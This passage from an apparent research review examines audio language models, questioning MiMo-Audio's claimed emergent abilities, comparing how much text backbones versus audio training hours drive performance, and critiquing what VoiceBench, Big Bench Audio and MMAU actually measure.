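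### What happened at 0.7 trillion tokens

All of Xiaomi's evidence for the jump comes from comparing earlier and later points in one training run of one model size. Emergence is usually defined by model size instead. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Xiaomi's comparison can't show whether a 1-billion-parameter model would make the same jump later or not at all.

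A single run also can't show whether the jump came from more audio or more training. Each update to the weights used 16.8 million tokens, so 0.7 trillion tokens correspond to about 42,000 updates. A model trained for 42,000 updates on repeated passes through a much smaller collection might improve just as suddenly. To credit the jump to new audio, Xiaomi would need to train two models for the same number of updates on different amounts of unique audio.

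It also isn't obvious which tokens the charts count. *MiMo-Audio* labels the horizontal axis "Train Tokens" and runs it from 0 to 2 trillion, but doesn't specify a stage, and the two stages together used 7.6 trillion. All four charts show tasks that require speech output, which helps narrow down the possibilities. If the count began with the first stage, 0.7 trillion tokens would fall in the middle of that stage, when the patch decoder was still untrained and the model couldn't produce meaningful speech. Counting only speech-related tokens from the start has the same problem, since the first stage had 1.4 trillion of them.

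The axis almost certainly starts at the beginning of the second stage, unless the curves come from a separate run. It could show all tokens in that stage or only the audio tokens. If it shows all tokens, and Xiaomi mixed text and audio evenly throughout, the jump came after the model had been trained to predict about 15 million hours of audio. If it shows only audio tokens, the figure is about 31 million hours. The model had already received roughly 62 million hours of audio as input in the first stage, so it had processed roughly 77 to 93 million hours in total by the time of the jump.

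So the zero point of the charts is also where the patch decoder's training began. The decoder shared its tables of code vectors with the already trained patch encoder, but its 16 layers were new. A model whose speech is unintelligible will fail at answering aloud and at spoken translation, whatever its other abilities, and its scores on both will rise when its speech becomes clear. Because the abilities appeared together, Xiaomi infers a shared underlying competence in speech, but they could also have appeared together because the decoder had begun to produce intelligible speech.

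The main problem with this explanation is that 15 million hours seems far more than a model needs to learn to talk. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes the SODA family of models, which were trained from scratch on about 305,000 hours of English speech, repeated about four times for a total of 1.2 million hours. Even the smallest SODA model, with 135 million parameters, could read text aloud well enough that a speech recogniser got only 11.2% of the words wrong. The comparison is loose because SODA has a different design and many more codes per second in its backbone. Still, MiMo-Audio could probably produce intelligible speech well before 0.7 trillion tokens, and the delay may have had more to do with using that speech to follow the examples in a prompt.

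Xiaomi could settle much of this with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) from the second stage. If the model could already read text aloud clearly at 0.3 trillion tokens but still failed at voice conversion, that would count against the decoder explanation. If reading aloud improved at the same point as the other four scores, that would support it. A chart of SpeechMMLU scores with spoken questions and written answers would also show whether anything changed that didn't depend on speaking.

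### Whether the choice of metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed a more general reason to distrust sudden jumps. They argue that a model may improve steadily while a strict metric hides the improvement until late. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a paper on the limits of language models, illustrates the argument with a metric of the form $x^n$. Suppose a correct answer is $n$ tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent. Then

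$$P(\text{whole answer correct}) = p^n.$$

For a ten-token answer, the score rises from 0.1% to 11% as $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 90% as $p$ reaches 0.99. Someone who tests only a few models across this range will see scores near zero and then a sudden jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right token, follow a predictable curve over the same range.

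This objection could apply to SpeechMMLU accuracy. Each answer is scored as right or wrong, and a spoken answer presumably counts only if the model picks the correct option and pronounces it recognisably. A decoder that improved gradually could therefore produce a steep rise in accuracy. Before the jump, scores were near zero, well below chance on a four-option test, which also suggests that the model mostly wasn't giving recognisable answers. Most of the knowledge was already in the text backbone before the audio training began.

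The other two metrics are continuous. Xiaomi scored translation with COMET, a neural network that rates translation quality, and voice conversion by similarity to the target voice. But COMET rates text, so Xiaomi must have transcribed the Chinese speech first, and transcription fails on garbled audio. The translation chart also starts at a score of 45, so "near-zero" doesn't literally describe that curve.

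Voice similarity can be measured without a transcript, so the voice conversion curve is the best evidence that the jump isn't just an effect of the metric. However, the top mark on the curve's axis is only 40%. Xiaomi's tokenizer scored 0.85 when it rebuilt English recordings, so if the two similarity measures are comparable, the converted voices were still far from matching the target voices after the jump.

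Researchers still disagree about how much of the emergence in text models is due to metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some of the smoother metrics measure the wrong thing. The Brier score, for example, is the squared error of the model's probabilities, so lower is better. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% averages 0.75. The second model scores better even though neither has learned anything about the questions. The paper finds that some abilities still appear abruptly under continuous metrics, once the pre-training loss (the average prediction error) falls below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, also disputes that the jumps vanish, and points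 to tasks such as modular arithmetic and French-English translation.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a loss-based definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This suits Xiaomi's evidence better than the definition based on size, because loss falls during a single training run while the model's size stays fixed. Xiaomi hasn't published the audio loss curve that would show whether the four abilities appeared at a particular loss, or whether the loss itself dropped suddenly at the same time.

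### Learning a task or recognising one

A model that succeeds after 16 examples may have learned the task from them, or they may only have shown it which existing skill to use. *AudioICL-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these possibilities by using newly invented rules in every prompt. In one task, a drum sound between two spoken digits stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the assignment changes each time. The open model Qwen3-Omni scored 34% with no examples, which is about chance, and 98.7% with five.

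Qwen3-Omni did much worse when the rules were harder to combine or the task depended on timing. It scored 10.0% on sums with two drum sounds, 8.0% at judging how long a burst of noise lasted, and zero at decoding Morse code. The Gemini model in the comparison failed at the same kinds of task and did worse than Qwen3-Omni on most of the others.

Qwen3-Omni's result shows that an audio model with far fewer reported hours of training audio than MiMo-Audio can learn simple new rules from examples, at least when it answers in text. Voice conversion falls between the two kinds of learning. The pair of voices may be new in each prompt, but MiMo-Audio may already have nearly learned to repeat a sentence in another voice by reading aloud and continuing recordings with several speakers. Scoring MiMo-Audio on *AudioICL-Bench* at several points in training would be more informative, because the model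 can't answer that benchmark from prior knowledge.

### The SODA models

Manakul and colleagues later trained SODA, a set of audio models in several sizes from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, with next-token prediction. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens, mostly speech with transcripts, and report that they saw no strong emergent speech or audio skills from pre-training alone.

Some abilities improved much more with model size than others. The transcription error rate fell from 28.1% in the smallest model to 5.0% in the largest, and the score on HellaSwag, a text test of common sense, rose from 28.7% to 52.6%. Manakul and colleagues describe the gains in text knowledge as emergent. The score for noticing acoustic inconsistencies in a recording, such as a change of speaker, rose only from 70.0% to 70.4%. Manakul and colleagues suspect that the tokens or the quality of the data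 limit this ability more than model size does.

SODA did not reproduce the jump in ability that Xiaomi reported for MiMo-Audio, but this is weak evidence against Xiaomi's claim. SODA trained on 1.2 million hours of audio, counting repeats. That is less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of the training hours at which MiMo-Audio's jump occurred, so SODA would not have reached a threshold at 15 million hours. SODA also started without a text-trained backbone, and its developers tested new skills mainly by fine-tuning, whereas Xiaomi put examples in the prompt.

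One of the fine-tuning experiments does support a weaker version of Xiaomi's view, that audio training teaches things text training can't. Manakul and colleagues fine-tuned several 600-million-parameter models to translate speech into English while keeping the speaker's voice. A model with no pre-training scored 3.5 on a standard measure of translation quality when translating from Spanish, and one pre-trained only on text scored 3.0. SODA, which was pre-trained on English audio, scored 13.5. An earlier version, pre-trained on the same number of tokens but in eight languages including Spanish, scored 20.9, although it was worse than SODA on most English tests.

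## The case that the text backbone matters more than audio hours

People could type most of the requests they make to a voice assistant. Someone who asks aloud how to descale a kettle needs the same answer as someone who types the question, and a good text model can already give that answer. On this view, audio training only has to get the question into the backbone in a usable form, and further hours of audio add little.

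The amount of text used in training makes it plausible that the text backbone matters more than audio hours. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a text token corresponds to about 320 milliseconds of speech. At that rate, Xiaomi's 100 million hours of audio correspond to about 1.1 trillion text tokens. MiMo-Audio's two training stages included 3.8 trillion tokens of text, in addition to the backbone's earlier training.

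If the text backbone matters more than audio hours, a model with little audio training should do well on spoken questions, and a better backbone should improve its answers without more audio.

### Training a model to answer speech as it answers text

Adding speech to a text model usually costs it some ability. Cuervo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, attribute the loss to two changes. Forgetting is a change in how the model handles written input. Misalignment is a difference between its predictions from speech and its predictions from the same content in writing. They measure both with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

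$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over every token that could come next. Let $T$ be the original text model, $S$ the speech-adapted model, $w$ a written passage and $c$ the same passage with parts of it spoken. Summed over many passages,

$$\text{forgetting} = D\big(T(\cdot \mid w)\,\|\,S(\cdot \mid w)\big), \qquad \text{misalignment} = D\big(S(\cdot \mid w)\,\|\,S(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

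Their remedy is distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The original text model is the teacher and receives the written passage, while the student receives the partly spoken version:

$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(T(\cdot \mid w)\,\|\,S(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Suppose the passage so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 10%, and the student, working from a recording, gives them 60% and 40%. The loss is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)$, or about 0.23. Ordinary training rewards only the word that came next in the recording, while distillation also passes on the teacher's probabilities for the other words. The student therefore gets more information from each recording and is less likely to drift from the teacher's knowledge.

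Cuervo and colleagues tested this on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a text model from Alibaba. They trained it on read and conversational speech, using ordinary training, distillation and mixtures of the two. Under ordinary training, misalignment increased as they added more speech. This is probably in large part because the recordings cover far fewer subjects than web text, but misalignment still grew with synthetic speech made from web text. With distillation, misalignment fell as training went on, even on subjects the recordings barely covered, though it levelled off above zero.

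They then built two finished models, SALAD-3B and SALAD-7B, from 141,612 hours of natural speech. To cover the missing subjects, they sorted web text into 128 topic clusters, measured the misalignment in each, and synthesised speech from a selection of passages weighted heavily towards the most misaligned clusters. Relative to its size, a cluster with twice the misalignment of another supplied 32 times as many passages. The synthetic speech totalled roughly 1,400 hours, or 1% of the natural speech.

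The table gives average accuracy on spoken versions of six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. The last column is the drop from the original text model's score on the written versions.

| System | Spoken accuracy | Drop from text |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD-3B | 72.0 | 4.6 |
| Cascade: Whisper and Qwen2.5-3B | 73.8 | 2.5 |
| SALAD-7B | 75.4 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 5.0 |
| Cascade: Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 2.2 |
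| GLM-4-Voice-9B | 63.4 | 20.1 |

Cuervo and colleagues estimate that Qwen2.5-Omni used more than ten times as much audio as SALAD, although Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much of that was speech. The cascades are even better evidence that the backbone matters, since their text models had no audio training and still scored highest at each size.

The results with synthetic speech also show that the subject matter of the audio can matter more than the amount. On the science questions in OpenBookQA, SALAD-3B scored 65.5% before this extra training and 76.7% after it. When Cuervo and colleagues chose the same amount of text at random, it scored 71.9%. Part of the overall rise could come from the voice, because the test questions and the synthetic training speech used the same one. The voice can't explain the difference between targeted and random selection, since both used it.

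SALAD-7B supports this view less well. Its backbone is more than twice as large as SALAD-3B's, and the larger backbone raised the cascade's accuracy by 5.6 points but SALAD's by only 3.4. Improving the text model doesn't necessarily improve the speech model by as much, even with the same audio and much the same method.

### ConvexLLM's interface and scores

ConvexLLM, from October 2026, applies distillation to a newer backbone. It connects the Whisper-large-v3 encoder to Qwen3.5-9B through the C-GATE interface, which picks the 16 text embeddings for each blend in much the same way as attention works inside a language model. A small layer converts the averaged encoder output at position $t$ into a query $q_t$, a list of 512 numbers. Another layer converts the embedding of every vocabulary entry $v$ into a key $k_v$ of the same length. An entry's score depends on how well its key matches the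 query, and the scores of the 16 best entries, $S_t$, determine their weights:

$$s_{t,v} = \frac{q_t^{\top} k_v}{\sqrt{512}\,\tau_r}, \qquad \alpha_{t,v} = \frac{\exp(s_{t,v}/0.7)}{\sum_{u \in S_t}\exp(s_{t,u}/0.7)}$$

The learned number $\tau_r$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best match. If a vowel is unclear, for example, both "ship" and "sheep" might get some weight, and the backbone could use the rest of the sentence to distinguish them.

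Using several entries per position was essential. When Hsu and colleagues limited a smaller version of the model to one, it got more than 86% of words wrong in transcription.

They trained ConvexLLM in three stages: first the interface alone, then the encoder as well, and finally the backbone's layers too. The table of text embeddings stayed fixed throughout. In the last stage they used distillation wherever the spoken content also existed in writing:

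$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid w, y_{<i})\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid a, x, y_{<i})\big)$$

The teacher, an unmodified copy of Qwen3.5-9B, receives the written request. The student receives the audio and any accompanying written instruction. Both predict the next token of the reply, given the reply so far. The student was trained in the ordinary way on other examples, such as descriptions of music.

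Hsu and colleagues ran all the models themselves, so some scores below differ slightly from the developers' own. The VoiceBench scores are their averages across eleven subsets. The last column gives the percentage of words each model got wrong on clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard transcription test based on audiobooks.

| Model | Reported audio hours | VoiceBench | MMAU test-mini | Transcription errors |
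|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvexLLM | At most 0.271M | 75.36 | 62.50 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.52M | 51.53 | 52.63 | 2.29 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | About 2M | 59.79 | 59.63 | 1.76 |
| Kimi-Audio | About 13M | 70.26 | 66.23 | 1.40 |
| MiMo-Audio | Over 100M | 67.01 | 76.63 | 3.19 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | "Millions" | 73.04 | 74.23 | 1.72 |

ConvexLLM beat Kimi-Audio by 5 points and MiMo-Audio by 8 on VoiceBench, after training on a small fraction of the audio those models reportedly used. Its biggest leads were on knowledge and reasoning. It scored 90.33 on OpenBookQA, against 82.40 for Kimi-Audio and 75.80 for MiMo-Audio, and 80.40 on the BBH reasoning puzzles, against 68.40 and 71.60.

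ConvexLLM's lead over MiniCPM-o 4.5 is much less secure, because it comes from a single subset, SpeechMMLU, where ConvexLLM scored 73.42 and MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 40.70. The two models were only 2.6 points apart on MMSU, another set of spoken exam questions, so the SpeechMMLU format may have lowered MiniCPM-o 4.5's score. Without SpeechMMLU, MiniCPM-o 4.5 averages 76.3 and ConvexLLM averages 75.6, which is still ahead of Kimi-Audio and MiMo-Audio.

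### Where ConvexLLM is weaker

MiMo-Audio beat ConvexLLM by 14 points on MMAU, the benchmark of questions about sounds. The difference was 17 points for environmental sound, 15 for music and 11 for speech. ConvexLLM also made more transcription errors on clean recordings than nine of the ten models in the comparison.

Spoken questions seem to depend mostly on the backbone, while questions about sound seem to depend on audio training. A backbone can learn from text that a bassoon is a woodwind instrument, but not what one sounds like. Among the other four models with usable totals in the table, MMAU scores rise with audio hours. But the two models with the most audio are also newer than Qwen2-Audio and have better text models and higher VoiceBench scores.

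Transcription doesn't fit this reading. MiMo-Audio had the most audio training and the highest error rate, and ConvexLLM's errors probably have more to do with its interface than with a shortage of audio. Hsu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter versions of ConvexLLM with three different interfaces. The version with a plain MLP got 2.10% of words wrong, a lower error rate than that of the finished 9-billion-parameter model.

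ConvexLLM differs from MiMo-Audio in its backbone, encoder, interface, training method and data mix, as well as in hours of audio, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of any one difference. ConvexLLM's backbone is newer and somewhat larger, which fits the claim that the backbone matters most, but distillation could also have contributed a lot. Separating these effects would require applying ConvexLLM's recipe to Kimi-Audio's backbone, or training Qwen3.5-9B on 13 million hours of audio.

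### A controlled comparison of interfaces

The 2-billion-parameter versions come closer to a controlled experiment. They share an encoder, a backbone and the data for the final stage, and each has an interface of about 1.7 million parameters. Hsu and colleagues trained these versions in the ordinary way and tested each on spoken and written forms of the same requests. The unmodified backbone scored 60.55 on the written form.

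| Interface | VoiceBench, spoken | VoiceBench, written | MMAU test-mini | Transcription errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GATE | 60.35 | 63.20 | 59.40 | 2.46 |
| MLP | 58.80 | 62.72 | 60.70 | 2.10 |
| Q-Former | 54.19 | 61.63 | 61.40 | 2.49 |

With the same audio, the choice of interface changed the VoiceBench score by up to 6 points. Most of that gap comes from the Q-Former's lower score, perhaps because it compresses every recording into 64 vectors regardless of length. C-GATE beat the simple MLP by only about 1.6 points, with one training run each.

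All three versions averaged higher on written requests than the unmodified backbone, but there was some forgetting. On BBH, the written score fell from 76.60 to 68.20 with C-GATE and to 56.20 with the Q-Former. The gains came mainly from open questions, where the judge grades the quality of the reply, so adaptation may have improved the style of answers while weakening reasoning.

The effect of backbone size is more striking. The 9-billion-parameter ConvexLLM scored 15 points higher than the 2-billion-parameter C-GATE model on VoiceBench but only 3 points higher on MMAU, and it transcribed clean recordings almost equally well. The two models were adapted on similar amounts of audio. ConvexLLM was also trained with distillation, so the larger backbone may not account for all 15 points. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if the backbone supplied the knowledge and reasoning but little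 of the ability to interpret sound.

The interface explains little of ConvexLLM's deficit on MMAU, since all three versions scored within 2 points of one another. But MMAU may not be a very demanding test of audio understanding. The version limited to one text embedding per position could hardly transcribe anything, yet it still scored 51.80. Many of its correct answers must have required only rough information about the sound, or none at all.

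### Ultravox and the effect of changing the backbone

Ultravox, a family of open models from the company formerly called Fixie.ai, takes this approach furthest because the developers leave the text model's weights unchanged. *Introducing Ultravox v0.5* (Koch, 2025) describes the aim as adding speech to strong text models without harming their reasoning.

The Whisper encoder produces 50 vectors a second. According to the model's code, *ultravox_model.py*, the interface joins groups of consecutive vectors (eight by default) and passes them through two layers into the backbone's input space. Training uses the same kind of distillation as ConvexLLM. The developers take transcribed recordings, have Llama 3.1 8B continue each transcript, and train the interface so that the frozen backbone produces the same probabilities from the audio as from the transcript. In recent versions they also adjust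 the encoder. The backbone's weights never change, so this training cannot make it forget anything.

This takes little audio. According to its release notes, Ultravox *v0.4.1* was trained on more than 10,000 hours of speech. Training on eight H100 processors took one day with the 8-billion-parameter backbone and three days with the 70-billion one. The company used much more audio for version 0.5 but didn't say how much.

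Ultravox comes with several backbones, so it is a useful test of the second prediction. The figures for version 0.6 come from the *Model Card for Ultravox*, and those for version 0.7 from Ultravox's later card.

| Version | Backbone | Backbone parameters | Big Bench Audio | Transcription errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Llama 3.1 | 8B | 69.70 | 2.09 |
| 0.6 | Gemma 3 | 27B | 83.84 | 2.73 |
| 0.6 | Qwen 3 | 32B | 84.22 | 2.88 |
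| 0.6 | Llama 3.3 | 70B | 85.48 | 2.55 |
| 0.7 | GLM-4.6 | 355B | 91.80 | 2.28 |

Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters within version 0.6 added 16 points on Big Bench Audio's reasoning puzzles, apparently with the same mix of training audio, though transcription got slightly worse. Letting the GLM-4.6 version write out its reasoning before answering raised its score further, to 97.00, with no change to the audio components. Ultravox (2025) says it chose GLM-4.6 for its ability to follow instructions and use tools, which customers had asked for. The published download for version 0.7 has only 0.7 billion parameters, about 0.2% as many as the backbone that does the reasoning.

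Small differences between these scores mean little. Ultravox first reported 82.70 on Big Bench Audio for its 70-billion-parameter version 0.5 model, but the version 0.6 card lists the same model at 90.15. Comparisons with closed systems are even less reliable. The version 0.7 card lists GPT-4o's audio model at 82.80 on this benchmark, while Xiaomi's report lists it at 70.2 with written answers. Ultravox also gave version 0.7 special instructions about where to put its final answer, which can help with automatic scoring. A 16-point difference between two models on the same card is harder to dismiss.

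### The audio already used to train the encoder

The main objection is that these models still depend on extensive audio training, which their encoders received earlier. OpenAI trained the encoder in ConvexLLM on 1 million hours of speech with loosely matched transcripts and 4 million hours with machine-generated ones, more than 18 times the audio Hsu and colleagues used for adaptation. Before they began, the encoder could already handle a wide range of voices, microphones and background noise.

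Adding the encoder's hours brings ConvexLLM's total to about 5.3 million. Kimi-Audio's 13 million hours is then about two and a half times as much, down from 48 times, while MiMo-Audio's total is still at least 19 times as large. Even this comparison isn't fair, because other models also start from pretrained encoders whose audio may be missing from their reported totals.

The objection refutes the claim that a voice assistant needs little audio, but not the narrower claim that the encoder's hours of audio training are needed only once. After that, anyone can download the encoder and attach it to each new text model. Whisper was also trained to turn speech into text, so ConvexLLM's result suggests that audio training for transcription is enough for answering spoken questions. Unlike MiMo-Audio, the model never had to learn to predict sound.

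SALAD gives some evidence that the encoder needn't be a speech recogniser. Cuervo and colleagues used a frozen copy of Mimi, the audio tokenizer from Moshi. Its output describes the sounds of speech in more detail than Whisper's but is much less like text, so the interface and backbone had to do more of the mapping from sound to language. SALAD-3B still came within 2 points of the cascade that used Whisper. However, the 141,612 hours don't include the audio used to train Mimi. A more direct test would be to train an encoder from scratch on ConvexLLM's 271,000 hours and keep the rest of the recipe the same.

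### What the text teacher cannot supply

Distillation has a weakness that more audio wouldn't fix. The teacher receives only the user's words, like the text model in a cascade. The student's loss is lowest when it responds as the teacher does, so training pushes it to give the same reply to "I'm fine" whether the voice shakes or not. The encoder's output may still carry the shakiness, but this training doesn't teach the backbone to use it.

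ConvexLLM partly addresses this problem by including emotion-recognition examples in its training data. These can teach it to name an emotion when asked, but not to respond differently to an upset user. The developers' GitHub page for *Ultravox* describes understanding timing and emotion as a feature for future versions. A developer could also add a note such as "said in a shaking voice" to the teacher's text, but this would require recordings with reliable tone labels, which are much scarcer than transcripts.

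ConvexLLM, SALAD and Ultravox also answer in text. Ultravox's commercial service adds speech with synthesisers from ElevenLabs and Cartesia, whose training audio is not included in these totals. The evidence for the backbone view therefore covers how a model understands a spoken request and what it says in reply, but not how its voice sounds.

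## The case that headline benchmarks cannot show the gap

The evidence for the previous two views comes largely from VoiceBench, MMAU and Big Bench Audio. On a third view, scores on these tests reveal little about how far open models are behind closed ones, because the tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning about words that the user could have typed. If a frightened caller asks two assistants whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, both might answer correctly while only one notices the fear and reassures the caller. The two assistants could easily get the same score on VoiceBench. If closed systems are ahead mainly in abilities like this, an open model could come first on every popular benchmark and still be behind.

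### VoiceBench

Open models already rank first on VoiceBench. The current ranking averages nine subsets, one more than the published version. The last column below leaves out IFEval, the subset with strict formatting rules.

| System | Access | Replies in | Overall | Without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Open | Text | 89.39 | 89.5 |
| Ultravox with GLM-4.7 | Open | Text | 88.86 | 90.4 |
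| Cascade: Whisper and GPT-4o | Closed | Text | 87.80 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | Closed | Speech | 86.75 | 88.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | Open | Speech | 76.91 | 78.9 |
| Nemotron 3 VoiceChat | Open | Speech, full duplex | 58.10 | 63.2 |
| Moshi | Open | Speech, full duplex | 29.51 | 31.9 |

Nvidia has published the weights of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Most of its lead over the cascade comes from IFEval, where it is 12 points ahead. On the other eight subsets the two are 0.3 points apart on average, and Ultravox comes first. These differences are too small to show that either open model is better than GPT-4o, but they rule out either being much worse on this test.

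The cascade's score is good evidence for the third view. GPT-4o receives only a transcript in the cascade, yet the cascade scores a point higher than GPT-4o-Audio. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 8B lowers the cascade's score by 10 points, to 77.48. VoiceBench scores evidently depend much more on the strength of the text model than on whether that model receives any sound.

The ranking also leaves out most of the closed systems that matter. Its closed entries all use GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. It doesn't include Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok Voice, or OpenAI's newer GPT-Realtime and GPT-Live, so a model can rank first without being compared with any of them.

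Both open leaders reply in text. Among open models that reply in speech, Kimi-Audio ranks highest, and it is almost 10 points behind GPT-4o-Audio. Some newer open models that speak, such as Qwen3-Omni and MiMo-Audio, aren't in the ranking, so the real difference may be smaller.

### Big Bench Audio

Recent closed systems do appear in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The scores below, from late November 2026, are for spoken reasoning puzzles.

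| Model | Big Bench Audio | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ming-3.0-audio-flash | 99.8% | Unclear |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 99.7% | Unclear |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | Closed |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | 97.7% | Closed |
| Step-Audio R1.1 | 97.6% | Reportedly open |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 90.1% | Closed |
| GPT-4o audio | 54.3% | Closed |
| Freeze-Omni | 33.4% | Open |
| Nemotron 3 VoiceChat | 27.0% | Open |
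| PersonaPlex | 19.1% | Open |
| Moshi | 4.4% | Open |

The top two models differ by one answer out of 1,000. Of the 43 models that Artificial Analysis tested, 14 scored above 95%. The test can no longer usefully rank these models.

The leaderboard doesn't mark which models have published weights, so it is harder to tell which of the leaders are open. Earlier Ming and Step-Audio models had public weights, but that is poor evidence that their successors do, as Mistral's change of terms for Voxtral 3 shows. StepFun reportedly published the weights of Step-Audio R1.1. If so, an open model is about two points below the top score and several points above GPT-Live-1.

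The open full-duplex models are far behind. gu-log's *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron 3 VoiceChat* (2026), a repost of a note by Artificial Analysis, lists Nemotron 3 VoiceChat, PersonaPlex, FLM-Audio, Moshi and Freeze-Omni as open-weights models. None of them gets more than a third of the puzzles right. Saturation at the top hides differences among the leaders, but the benchmark still shows a very large gap between GPT-Live-1 and the open models that converse in a similar way. However, GPT-Live-1 can use a much larger backend, so this isn't a comparison of voice models alone.

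Much of the score seems to depend on how long a model reasons before it answers. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 71.8% at its minimal reasoning setting and 96.6% at its high one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live rose from 71.3% to 96.6% with the same change. Each model gained about 25 points with no change to its training audio or number of parameters.

### MMAU and MMAU-Pro

MMAU's questions are about the sound itself, so it should be a better test of audio ability than VoiceBench, but scores on it are also close to the human level. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) gives the human average as 82.23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80.7% on test-mini is the highest 2026 score for a closed model in these comparisons, and the model scored 78.8% on the main test. Both scores come from *FireRedAudio* (2026), an open-model project whose developers ran Gemini themselves.

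Among open models, Qwen3-Omni scored 77.4% on test-mini in tests by Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026, *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*). *FireRedAudio* lists Step-Audio 2 at 78.0%, but that is probably the full version, not the open "mini" one. The best open and closed scores are therefore about 3 points apart, and different teams measured them.

Very small models do surprisingly well on MMAU. *Samsone* (2026) describes a model with 134 million parameters that beat Qwen2-Audio, which is about 60 times larger. *Mizar* (2026) reports that a 159-million-parameter model scored above several models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A good MMAU score is therefore weak evidence of the abilities people associate with a very large model. The results don't show that size is irrelevant, because the larger models in these comparisons tend to be older.

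MMAU-Pro leaves more room for improvement. *MMAU-Pro* puts human accuracy at 77.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model it tested in 2025, at 59.2%. In May 2026, the highest overall score listed by Wizwand, a results aggregator, on its page *Instruction Following and Open-ended question answering on MMAU-Pro* was 65.29%. That score was achieved with MAPO, a training method from *Escape the Language Prior* (2026) that aims to stop audio models from falling back on text as they reason. The closed models in that comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison doesn't show that open models have overtaken current closed ones.

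Qwen3-Omni's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash also depends on the type of question. Wizwand lists Qwen3-Omni's instruction-tuned version at 61.84%, 2.6 points above Gemini. On the 4,593 multiple-choice questions, the two are almost level, at 57.84% and 57.39%. Nearly all of the lead comes from 625 open-ended questions, where Qwen3-Omni scored 87.38% and Gemini 67.5%. Foo and colleagues found that open models did slightly better on those questions without audio (67.9% on average) than with it (66.0%). MAPO's lead is more convincing because it also beat Gemini by 4.6 points on multiple choice.

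### Answering without the audio

Some MMAU questions can be answered from their wording alone. One asks for the source of "the moo sound", which any text model can work out. To measure how common this is, Foo and colleagues gave eight open models the written questions and options without the audio. They also tested each model's text backbone as it was before audio training. The table shows average accuracy.

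| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Text backbone | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU test-mini | 68.6 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 25.0 |
| MMAR | 56.5 | 34.2 | 30.4 | 25.0 |
| MMAU-Pro, multiple choice | 50.0 | 36.0 | 29.5 | 25.9 |

Foo and colleagues report that the models kept 60–72% of their scores without audio. That range makes the problem look worse than it is, since a model that guessed every MMAU answer would "keep" 36% of the average score. Counting only accuracy above chance gives a fairer figure for MMAU:

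$$\frac{44.6 - 25}{68.6 - 25} \approx 0.45$$

The same calculation gives about 29% for MMAR and 42% for MMAU-Pro. Audio still accounts for more than half of the models' score above chance, although the share varies widely. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% on MMAU without audio and 75.0% with it, whereas Phi-4 Multimodal rose from 29.0% to 60.4%. A table of ordinary MMAU scores would put Audio Flamingo 3 well ahead, even though audio improved Phi-4's score by more than twice as much.

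Foo and colleagues also cut the clips into two to five pieces and tested each piece separately. Of the questions that a model could answer only with audio, just 3–4% seemed to need the whole clip. This result is less secure because a question counted as solvable from a fragment if any one piece led to a correct answer. With five pieces and four answer options, random guessing would produce at least one correct answer 76% of the time.

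Training can raise a benchmark score without improving a model's use of sound. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two open audio models further on about 10,000 multiple-choice questions. Qwen2-Audio gained 14.8 points on MMAU after training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct final answers. It gained 11.2 points when silence replaced the test clips. Another version, trained only on silent audio, gained 7.6 points on the real recordings.

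Part of the improvement came from learning the format. The share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that matched none of the options fell from 17.2% before training to 7.6% afterwards. The gains largely disappeared when Chen and colleagues asked for free answers instead of giving options. Silence may itself disturb a model's output, so it is a less clean control than leaving out the audio, but both methods support the same conclusion.

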